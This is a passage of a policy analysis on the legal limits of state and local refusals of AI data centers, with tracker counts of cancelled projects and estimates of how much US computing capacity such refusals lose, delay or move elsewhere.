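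Supporters also promised that data centers would pay more. According to *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026), the law directs federal regulators to make large data centers pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they need. The office of Senator Martin Heinrich, a sponsor, estimated that data centers would contribute about $55 billion to transmission over ten years, roughly $35 billion more than under existing policy. If regulators enforce this requirement, states will have a weaker case for refusing data centers in order to protect ratepayers.

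#### How Congress could go further

Congress could probably override local zoning for data centers, because they serve customers across state lines, but it could not order a county board to approve a rezoning. In *New York v. United States* (1992) and *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot make state or local officials carry out a federal programme. Congress would have to declare that the county's rule does not apply, or create a federal permit that replaces the local one. Congress can require state utility commissions to consider a federal standard, as the House's electricity bill would. The Court allowed such a requirement in *FERC v. Mississippi* (1982).

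Reason cites the Telecommunications Act of 1996 as a precedent. That law let local zoning boards decide on mobile phone towers but limited their reasons for refusing. A board must decide within a reasonable time, explain a refusal in writing and support it with substantial evidence. It cannot refuse a tower over radio emissions that meet federal limits, or adopt rules that effectively prohibit wireless service.

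A similar law for data centers would probably defeat a citywide ban like the one in Trenton, Ohio. But a town may have no signal without a phone tower nearby, whereas it can use AI without a local data center. Congress would therefore need a different reason to override local decisions, probably national security or the country's total need for compute.

### Whether emergency powers could force a connection

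Overcash (2026) argues in *How Trump can fight data center bans* that the president already has the legal tools to override state moratoria. The emergency laws on electricity and defense production give that argument only limited support.

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order "temporary connections of facilities" and the generation or delivery of electricity during a war or an energy emergency. The secretary used it in January 2026 to let PJM direct data centers to start their backup generators. An order to connect a new data center would be much harder to justify, because the usual emergency is a shortage of electricity, which another 500 MW of demand would make worse. The administration could cite this year's conflict with Iran as a war, but it would still have to explain how the connection addressed an energy emergency, or why a permanent campus needed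 a temporary order.

Another part of the Act weakens the argument further, because since 1992 it has barred orders that require the transmission of electricity directly to its final user. Congress added this ban to stop FERC from opening retail markets that states wanted to keep closed. The ban covers orders under the whole Act, though the secretary might argue that emergency orders are different.

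The Defense Production Act of 1950 is broader. Its main powers, which Congress has to renew periodically, let the president make companies accept contracts for national defense and fill them before other orders. If the military needed a data center for its AI systems, the government could use the Act to move the project ahead of other customers for turbines, transformers and chips. It might also demand priority from a utility. President Clinton used the Act in 2001 to keep natural gas flowing to a California utility that suppliers feared would not pay. But although the Act designates energy as a strategic material, under its terms that designation gives the president no new power to allocate electricity.

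A priority contract would get the developer its equipment sooner, but the developer would still need a site for it. The Act does not expressly override zoning, but it protects companies from liability for obeying an order under it. A developer fined for building without a local permit might try to use that protection as a defense. In April 2020, Trump invoked the Act to keep meat plants open while local health officials were closing some of them. The Agriculture Department relied mostly on guidance and pressure, so the episode left the conflict with local law largely unresolved.

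*Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) would constrain a president who went beyond these statutes. President Truman had seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court held 6–3 that he could not do this without authority from Congress. The government has authority to take private land for certain public uses, including military ones, if it pays for the land. It could build a military data center that way, but taking a site simply because a private AI company wanted it would stretch that authority.

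### The nuclear moratorium cases

Courts have considered a state pause on an energy-related industry before. In 1976 California stopped approving new nuclear plants until its energy commission could find that the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of the plants' high-level waste. Two utilities sued, arguing that only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety.

In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court agreed with the utilities about safety but upheld the moratorium. Its reasoning has three steps:

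1. The Atomic Energy Act gives the federal government control over radiation safety, so a state may not stop a nuclear plant because it considers the plant unsafe.
2. The Act leaves states their traditional authority over whether a power plant is needed, what it costs and how the state uses its land.
3. California said that a plant with nowhere to send its waste might have to shut down, which would leave customers paying for it. That is an economic reason, so the moratorium was lawful.

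The utilities suspected that California's real concern was safety. The Court declined to look for a hidden motive, partly because legislators vote for the same law for different reasons. It also noted that states could refuse nuclear plants on economic grounds anyway. The moratorium was still in force four decades later, because the federal government had not solved the waste problem.

In *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019), a company that wanted to mine a large uranium deposit under private land challenged Virginia's ban on uranium mining. Federal law regulates the later steps of processing the ore and storing the waste, but not mining on private land. The company argued that Virginia had banned the mining because the state feared radiation from those later steps.

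The Court upheld the ban 6–3. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for himself and two other justices, said judges should look at what a state law regulates, not why legislators passed it. Three others agreed that the ban was valid but did not join his broader criticism of examining motives. The decision helps states, but it does not bar courts from considering motive.

A pause like New York's is easier to defend than California's was. No federal law puts AI safety or data center construction under exclusive federal control, and the Federal Power Act leaves much of the regulation of retail power to the states. New York has also given reasons that states have always been able to consider, such as electricity costs, water and noise. Even if Congress took over the regulation of AI safety, a state that stopped data centers for those reasons could rely on both nuclear cases.

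### Limits on keeping power and charging for permits

A state cannot reserve its electricity for its own residents. New Hampshire tried in 1980, when its utility commission ordered the New England Power Company to stop exporting cheap hydroelectric power from dams in the state. In *New England Power Co. v. New Hampshire* (1982), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the order violated the Constitution's Commerce Clause, which prevents states from giving their residents first claim on goods sold across state lines.

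The decision does not prevent a state from putting households ahead of data centers in a shortage, if both are in the state and the rule treats local and outside companies alike. But it limits how much the state would gain, because the state could not order its power plants to keep the electricity its data centers saved.

The Supreme Court has also limited what governments can demand in exchange for a building permit. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), the state would let a family replace a beach house only if they let the public walk across their beach. The state said the larger house would block views of the ocean from the road. The Court held that such a demand must have an "essential nexus" with the harm the project would cause, and letting people walk along the beach did nothing for the view. In *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994), the Court added that the demand must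 be roughly proportional to that harm.

In 2013 the Court applied the same tests to demands for money. In *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024), a California county had charged a man $23,420 for road improvements before he could put up a small prefabricated house. The county argued that the tests did not apply because elected officials had set the fee for everyone. The justices unanimously disagreed, but they left open how closely a fee for a whole class of projects must match the effects of each one.

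A county can therefore charge a data center for the water main or fire engine it makes necessary, but would have trouble requiring a new ballpark in exchange for a building permit. Many counties get such things anyway, because a developer may agree to pay for them and has little reason to sue after getting what it wanted. These cases also don't cover some costs a state imposes, such as Ohio's minimum bills, which are a price for electricity service, and ordinary taxes, which are not permit conditions.

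### Making AI safety a condition of power

Suppose a state legislature passes a law forbidding utilities to supply a new 500 MW AI campus unless its operator accepts a set of rules, some of them about AI. The state would need a law because a utility commission has only the powers the state gives it and most utilities have a duty to serve. Courts do not appear to have decided a case like this, so the assessments below are predictions based on older cases.

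| Condition | Main legal question | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for grid upgrades and reduce demand in a shortage | Whether it stays within state authority over retail service | Defensible |
| Report electricity use, the number of chips and the size of large training runs | Whether the state can compel the disclosure | Probably defensible if it protects trade secrets |
| Secure the models and test them for dangerous abilities | Whether federal law displaces it or it burdens interstate commerce too heavily | Arguable, unless Congress preempts it |
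| Pay into a general AI safety fund | Whether it is a permit fee or a tax | Weak as a permit fee, stronger as a tax |
| Prevent models from expressing certain lawful opinions | Free speech | Very weak |
| Give the state's residents first use of the computing | Discrimination against interstate commerce | Weak |

The testing rule is the most important one for AI safety and the hardest to predict. It would probably survive if an AI company objected only that a test in one state would affect a model used in all fifty. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law against selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the pork sold there came from other states. A testing rule limited to models trained on the campus would have an even closer connection to the state. The company's objection would be much stronger if the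 rule also covered every model it trained elsewhere.

The permit cases would not apply directly to the testing rule, because it demands neither land nor a payment to the government. They would matter more for the safety fund, because a state that made the payment a condition of a building permit would have to show that the campus caused a comparable amount of harm. Nobody has a good way to calculate how much of the risk from an AI model comes from one 500 MW site.

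Conditions on what models say raise a different problem, because the government generally cannot withhold a benefit to make someone give up a constitutional right. The Supreme Court applied this principle in 2013, when it held that Congress could not require private groups receiving AIDS funding to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. Courts do not appear to have settled how far the First Amendment protects the output of AI models. But a state that cut off a data center's electricity because of political opinions its model expressed would be punishing the company for a viewpoint, which courts rarely allow. A rule against providing instructions for a biological weapon would be easier to defend, especially if it regulated security and testing instead of listing prohibited outputs.

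Reporting rules can also conflict with free speech law. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A report on whether a model is "socially harmful" might require similar judgments, unlike a count of chips, which is a plain fact.

Publicly owned utilities have somewhat more freedom in choosing their customers. When South Dakota ran a cement plant, the Supreme Court let it sell to residents first during a shortage because the state was acting as a seller, not a regulator. But in a 1984 case about Alaskan timber, four justices said that a state selling a product cannot use the sale to control what buyers do with it afterwards. A city utility that sold electricity on condition that the buyer trained its models in a certain way would be doing something similar. If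 the condition burdened interstate commerce, the city's ownership of the power might not excuse it.

The company that contracts for the electricity may also not control the AI models. At Saline Township, Related Digital is developing the site, Oracle is the tenant and OpenAI plans to use the computers. A state that attached conditions to electricity service would have to make each company include them in its contracts with the others. It could instead regulate AI developers directly, as California did in 2025 when it required the largest ones to publish their safety plans. That avoids questions about the duty to serve, but the state would give up the threat of withholding power.

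Either approach would probably attract the attention of the Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force. A state might reply that its power condition concerns data center infrastructure, which the December 2025 order exempts from the proposed preemption, but that exemption does not restrict the task force. The testing rule also regulates AI models, whatever the state calls it. A state that refused all new data centers above 100 MW because its grid was full would have a stronger legal case than one that offered them power in exchange for safety tests. If Congress preempted state AI safety laws, a state could lose its testing requirement but still refuse data centers if it could justify the refusal by cost or reliability, as California did in 1983.

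## How much computing capacity has been stopped, delayed or moved

States have a stronger legal case for refusing data centers than for regulating the AI inside them, so their influence depends largely on how much computing capacity a refusal removes. Three organisations count the projects that local opposition has stopped. Their totals reach hundreds of billions of dollars, but most of those projects were at an early stage, and nobody has traced how many reappeared elsewhere.

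### Three counts of stopped projects

Data Center Watch, part of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, has the broadest count because it includes projects that opponents have only delayed. Its *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* puts the total for 2025 at $156 billion or more, and Fortune (2026) puts the number of projects at 48 or more. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The second-quarter total fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that those 45 were more than half of the large projects the group began tracking that quarter.

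Heatmap, an energy news outlet, counts only data center cancellations that followed local opposition. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) reports that Heatmap found 25 in 2025, up from six in 2024, and that those 25 projects would have drawn at least 4.7 GW. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports more than $260 billion in cancellations in the first nine months of 2026, about half of it in the third quarter.

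The climate consultancy Relae, formerly Carbon Direct, counts only data centers that are at least 100 MW or that their developers described as serving AI. Its first full study, *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (Gutierrez, 2026), found that opponents had stopped or stalled 46 of these between January 2024 and mid-May 2026. Relae counted another 16 in the third quarter of 2026, compared with seven a year earlier (Johnson, 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*). Local governments denied seven of the 16 and banned four through zoning, and developers withdrew the other five (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*).

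| Tracker and period | What it counts | Projects | Announced value | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch, 2025 | Blocked or delayed | At least 48 | At least $156 billion | Not given |
| Data Center Watch, January to June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 120 | About $198 billion | Not given |
| Heatmap, 2025 | Cancelled | At least 25 | Under $130 billion | At least 4.7 GW |
| Heatmap, January to September 2026 | Cancelled | Not given | At least $260 billion | Not given |
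| Relae, January 2024 to May 2026 | Cancelled, withdrawn or stalled | 46 | $137 billion to $172 billion | 8.2 GW at the 15 projects that disclosed it |
| Relae, July to September 2026 | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion | Not given |

Heatmap's total for the third quarter of 2026 is twice Relae's. There appears to be no academic count that could settle which is more accurate. All three organisations sell data or advice about opposition to data centers, so they have some commercial interest in the problem looking large.

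### Why the totals are hard to interpret

A stalled project may still go ahead. Relae's list of 46 projects includes Project Blue near Tucson, which is under construction with the same power limit it had before the city refused it water. Data Center Watch's quarterly figures may also count some projects twice, since a project can stall in one quarter and be canceled in another.

Even a withdrawal can be temporary. Developers pulled out before a formal vote in 20 of Relae's 46 cases. In Indianapolis, Google withdrew a $1 billion project minutes before a council vote it seemed likely to lose. According to Gutierrez, withdrawing let the company reapply after three months instead of the year it would have had to wait after a denial. Officials in Pittsylvania County, Virginia, voted 5–2 to reject another developer's withdrawal and then 6–1 to deny the rezoning.

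Dollar values are a poor measure of computing capacity. Fortune puts the cost of the Saline Township project at $16 billion, more than twice the $7 billion expected earlier. Some announced values include the chips, while others cover only the buildings. At its earlier price, the Saline Township project would cost $5 billion per gigawatt, compared with about $13 billion for Project Blue and more than $55 billion for the Paducah campus. At those rates, Heatmap's $260 billion could represent between about 5 GW and 52 GW.

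The largest uncertainty is how many of these projects developers would otherwise have built. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026) argue in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* that most cancelled projects had no permits, tenant or grid connection. They work for SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells data center forecasts to investors. They estimate that 311 GW of the more than 410 GW seeking grid connections in Texas in April was "phantom" demand. Gizmodo cites a former energy strategist at Meta who expects developers to finish only about 10% of the projects they propose.

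Other gaps make the totals too low. Only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment, according to Heatmap, and its figures leave out some projects delayed by statewide pauses. Sites that developers abandon before announcing them do not appear in any count.

Industrial Info Resources, a market research firm, lists about $3 trillion of American data center projects due to start between 2026 and 2030. Heatmap's $260 billion is about 9% of that. By Heatmap's estimate, roughly $1 trillion of projects now face sustained or meaningful opposition, and opponents have defeated about half of the projects they contested this year. If they defeated half of that $1 trillion, it would be about a sixth of the $3 trillion, though the list surely contains phantom projects too.

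### Moratoria and state bills

Local restrictions have spread quickly, but counts of them differ widely. Heatmap's *How the Tech Industry Is Responding to Data Center Backlash* recorded more than 60 local moratoria or restrictive ordinances earlier in 2026. For August, McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026) gives more than 100, and the Georgetown Climate Center gives more than 530. McGuireWoods' count may be out of date, because it appears beside an estimate of $64 billion in blocked or delayed projects, far below Data Center Watch's totals by then. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found that most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction.

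Many of these places had no data center to stop. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) lists several recent examples:

- Santa Fe County, New Mexico, paused construction for 18 months while it writes land-use rules.
- Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium after developers approached neighbouring towns.
- Independence County, Arkansas, cited its limited water supply and banned data centers until 2031.
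- Superior, Wisconsin, passed a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data center in Hermantown, across the state line in Minnesota.

Knuhtsen and colleagues conclude that most moratoria are in places where they don't matter. Four Indiana counties with moratoria had no data centers and only early proposals, and Maine had less than 5 MW planned when its governor vetoed a statewide pause. Their Maine figure must leave out the Jay project, which was big enough to need an exemption from a 20 MW limit. They also count only the capacity a moratorium removes immediately. Superior's moratorium removed none, but it prevents Google from simply moving across the state line to Superior if Hermantown turns the company down.

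Bernard counted 473 data center bills in the 2026 state legislative sessions. Almost 90% of them are about data centers' costs and harms, and the number of such bills has clearly grown. About 11% (about 54 bills) offer incentives, down from about 32% (about 98 bills) in an earlier set. Because the earlier set covered several years, legislators may be proposing about as many incentives per year as before.

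Few of these measures become law, and states had enacted 47 by the end of July. Sixteen imposed new rules on data centers, nine cut existing incentives and twelve required a study or data collection. Statewide pauses have been much harder to pass. Legislators in at least 14 states had introduced restrictions on new development by July, according to Data Center Watch, but only New York had a pause in force.

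### Where the largest AI sites are

The places that refuse data centers only partly overlap with those that host the largest ones. Epoch AI tracks 99 large AI data centers worldwide, whose computing equipment can draw a combined 15.7 GW. Texas has 15, Ohio and Virginia have seven each, and Nebraska and Iowa have four each. The list is incomplete. In September, when it had 86 sites, Epoch AI estimated that they held 44% of the world's AI compute.

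The largest AI data center in operation is Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, followed by xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at about 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, at about 824 MW, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI expects Google DeepMind's Goodnight campus in Texas, a QTS campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, and Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana to set the next records for computing power between October 2027 and January 2028. None of these sites is in New York.

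But opposition is strong in some of the host states too. Virginia accounts for 11 of Relae's 46 projects, Indiana for seven and Texas for five, probably because developers propose more projects in those states. A state can lose projects to local opposition and still host some of the largest AI sites in the world.

The trade site Data Center Post reports 40 GW of American data centers in operation and another 24 GW under construction. The 4.7 GW of cancelled projects that Heatmap counted in 2025 is only about a fifth of the capacity under construction, though few of those projects had started construction.

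### Evidence of delay

Capacity due to open soon has barely changed, according to SemiAnalysis's figures. In the six months to June 2026, its forecast for the end of the year moved by about 1% for data centers that large technology companies build for themselves in North America, and by less than 5% for those they rent. The research firm Sightline Climate was much more pessimistic in February. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports that the firm expected 30% to 50% of the projects due in 2026, which total 16 GW, to open late or not at all. Up to 11 GW showed no sign of construction, according to *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (Axios, 2026).

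Knuhtsen and colleagues say Sightline missed much of the construction and accepted developers' unrealistic dates. They say the two largest builders alone had more under construction than the 5 GW Sightline found in the whole country. Even if Sightline's figures were right, they could not show how much delay came from refusals, because Sightline attributed the delays to power and equipment shortages as well as opposition.

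Opposition may still have a larger effect than SemiAnalysis's small revisions suggest. Most projects that counties reject in 2026 would have opened in 2028 or later, so losing them could not affect a forecast for the end of 2026. The revisions also came before New York's pause, the Texas audit and the third quarter's record cancellations.

The best-documented delay to a well-financed AI site is in New Mexico. Oracle and the developer STACK are building a Stargate campus in Doña Ana County. They planned to power it with two on-site gas plants, each supposed to stay just below the 250-ton threshold for a major source of pollution, but the state's environment department found that one could emit up to 521 tons of nitrogen oxides a year and the other 388. In March 2026, after about 7,155 public comments, the department ordered a hearing and extended its review. Oracle withdrew the applications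 in April and switched to fuel cells, which pollute much less.

The fuel cells still needed gas, and the pipeline to supply it was a bigger problem. The State Land Office had refused to let it cross state-owned land. Federal regulators then opened a full review of the route, partly because the state's historic preservation office had not signed off. The pipeline company said it had no workable alternative. In June, Oracle was still telling investors the campus would be ready in the first half of 2027, while Knuhtsen and colleagues expected it to get its first power in 2029.

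New Mexico's permits and land may have helped delay the campus by about two years, although the state never banned it. Oracle did not move the project, presumably because it had already committed too much to the site. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider this kind of delay rare. They say opposition seldom stops a large, financed project but can add months to each permit and hearing.

Opposition can also raise a site's costs without reducing its capacity. At least six of Stargate's American sites will use closed-loop cooling to address worries about water. Epoch AI (2026) thinks this will probably save time but raise costs.

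### Evidence of relocation

Industry analysts say that projects refused in one place move to another. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, large companies hold land in several places, and developers who expect to lose a vote often go to a friendlier county, change the design or choose unincorporated land where they need fewer approvals. They do not count these moves, and nobody else appears to have matched cancelled projects with their replacements.

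A city's refusal of a data center may change little nearby. In February 2026 the city council of San Marcos, Texas, voted 5–2 against a service agreement for a $1.5 billion data center. Two months later the county approved a campus where another developer, CloudBurst, plans 1.2 GW. CloudBurst's project did not replace the first, but people who had opposed the first over its effect on the area's power or water gained little from the council's vote.

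National figures show a shift between regions. Semafor's *US data center load set to double by 2028, report finds* (2026) cites a forecast by Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells, that Texas will have more than 40 GW by 2028, nearly 30% of the national total. Bloom expects California and Iowa to have smaller shares because power is in short supply there. A Microsoft data center planner told TechNewsWorld that Texas's energy market and relatively fast permits attract developers. Companies would probably have moved towards Texas even if no county had refused them, so we can't infer from the shift how many refused projects went there.

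There is even less evidence that projects have moved abroad. Epoch AI's list includes large sites in Malaysia, but nothing indicates that developers chose Malaysia because of opposition in the United States. Developers might also face opposition overseas, since TechSpot reports that Data Center Watch now sees similar campaigns in Europe, Australia and South Africa.

Only two of the 46 projects were in areas with a high concentration of low-income residents, by the federal threshold that Gutierrez uses. If refused projects move, some may therefore end up in poorer places that are less able to stop them. The study cannot confirm this, because it did not examine the projects that opponents failed to stop.

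### How much a state's refusal would cost the country

Suppose a state that would host 10% of the country's new capacity refuses all of it, and developers build 80% of the refused capacity elsewhere, a year late. The country would permanently lose 2% of its new capacity (10% × 20%) and get 8% a year late (10% × 80%). Smith, Hubbard and colleagues forecast 52 GW of growth between 2024 and 2030, so about 1 GW would be lost and 4.2 GW would arrive a year late. The average delay across all new capacity would be about a month.

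The 80% is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If only half of the refused capacity moved, the country would lose 5% and get another 5% late. The one-year delay is also uncertain. Knuhtsen and colleagues say it can take more than four years to go from buying land to opening a data center, but a company with a second site ready might lose only a few months.

If several large states refuse together, the remaining states have to absorb more. The others need to build only about 9% more than planned when one state with a 10% share of the country's new capacity refuses, but 80% more when states with half of it refuse. They might lack the power lines, workers or political support to build that much, so the last column of the table assumes they can build at most 25% more than planned.

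| Share of new capacity refused | If 80% can always move | If other states can build at most 25% more |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (one fairly large state) | 2% lost, 8% a year late | 2% lost, 8% a year late |
| 30% (roughly Texas's projected share) | 6% lost, 24% a year late | 12.5% lost, 17.5% a year late |
| 50% (several large states) | 10% lost, 40% a year late | 37.5% lost, 12.5% a year late |

With that limit, going from 10% to 50% multiplies the refused capacity by five but the permanent loss by almost 19. Large states could therefore cause far more permanent loss by acting together than by acting at different times. Texas alone could reach the limit, so its audit and its new governor's promise to restrict data centers matter more to national capacity than New York's pause.

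The table may overstate the loss if chips are scarcer than sites. Companies would then install the same number of chips at whichever sites were available, and a refusal would not reduce the country's computing capacity until sites ran short too. Knuhtsen and colleagues believe that early-stage sites are heavily oversupplied. If they are right, one state's refusal might reduce the country's capacity by even less than 2%.

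### Whether refusing sites gives leverage over AI

The most direct attempt to use data centers to influence AI is in Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced a national moratorium that would last until Congress adopts comprehensive AI safety laws and broad protections for workers, according to Bernard. The main weakness of acting state by state is that projects can move to another state, and a national pause would prevent that. Developers could still build abroad. With 24 GW already under construction, the pause's effect would also depend largely on whether it covered unfinished projects.

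A national moratorium has more support among the public than in Congress. Heatmap's *Most Americans Want a National Data Center Moratorium* reports majority support in Heatmap's own poll. More than seven in ten respondents opposed new data centers near their homes, up from just over four in ten the previous autumn. In November, some incoming Democratic leaders in the House urged a national moratorium, according to the planning news site that McLaren writes for. President Trump would presumably veto a moratorium.

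The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, instead offers a toolkit for state and local action. Opponents have won about half of their fights this year, so the cancellation figures suggest that this approach can stop a particular data center. They are weaker evidence that it can limit AI, because local victories would have to become common enough, in enough of the large host states, that developers ran out of good alternatives.

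People who worry about the dangers of advanced AI could reasonably disagree about whether to join these campaigns. Slower growth in compute might give researchers and governments more time to make AI safe. But in the example above, one state achieves an average delay of only a month, which would not help much. Refusals might also favour the largest companies, which have spare sites and experienced lawyers, over newer rivals. And if chips piled up while companies waited for sites, AI capability could jump when those sites opened. A broad coalition of states might cause a useful delay, but its members would mostly be worried about electricity bills and water, and many might drop out once developers agreed to pay for both.

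The industry's reply that projects simply move is plausible for early proposals, when a developer has spent little and may hold land elsewhere. It is wrong for a campus like Oracle's in New Mexico, and it becomes less true as more places refuse data centers. It also assumes that the next county will approve the project, while polls suggest that fewer counties will.

None of this gives a state much influence over what AI companies do with the compute they have. Bernard notes that many activists oppose data centers because they dislike AI itself, yet state bills almost never address that concern. At least 13 of the 43 bills in Congress mention AI in their titles, but none of the 43 has become law.

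If refusals made compute scarce, the AI companies would decide which uses to cut. A company with too few chips could limit its free chatbot, raise prices or give its safety researchers less computing time, and still train its most powerful model on schedule. A state that refused a data center to slow the riskiest AI work could not make the company cut that work first.
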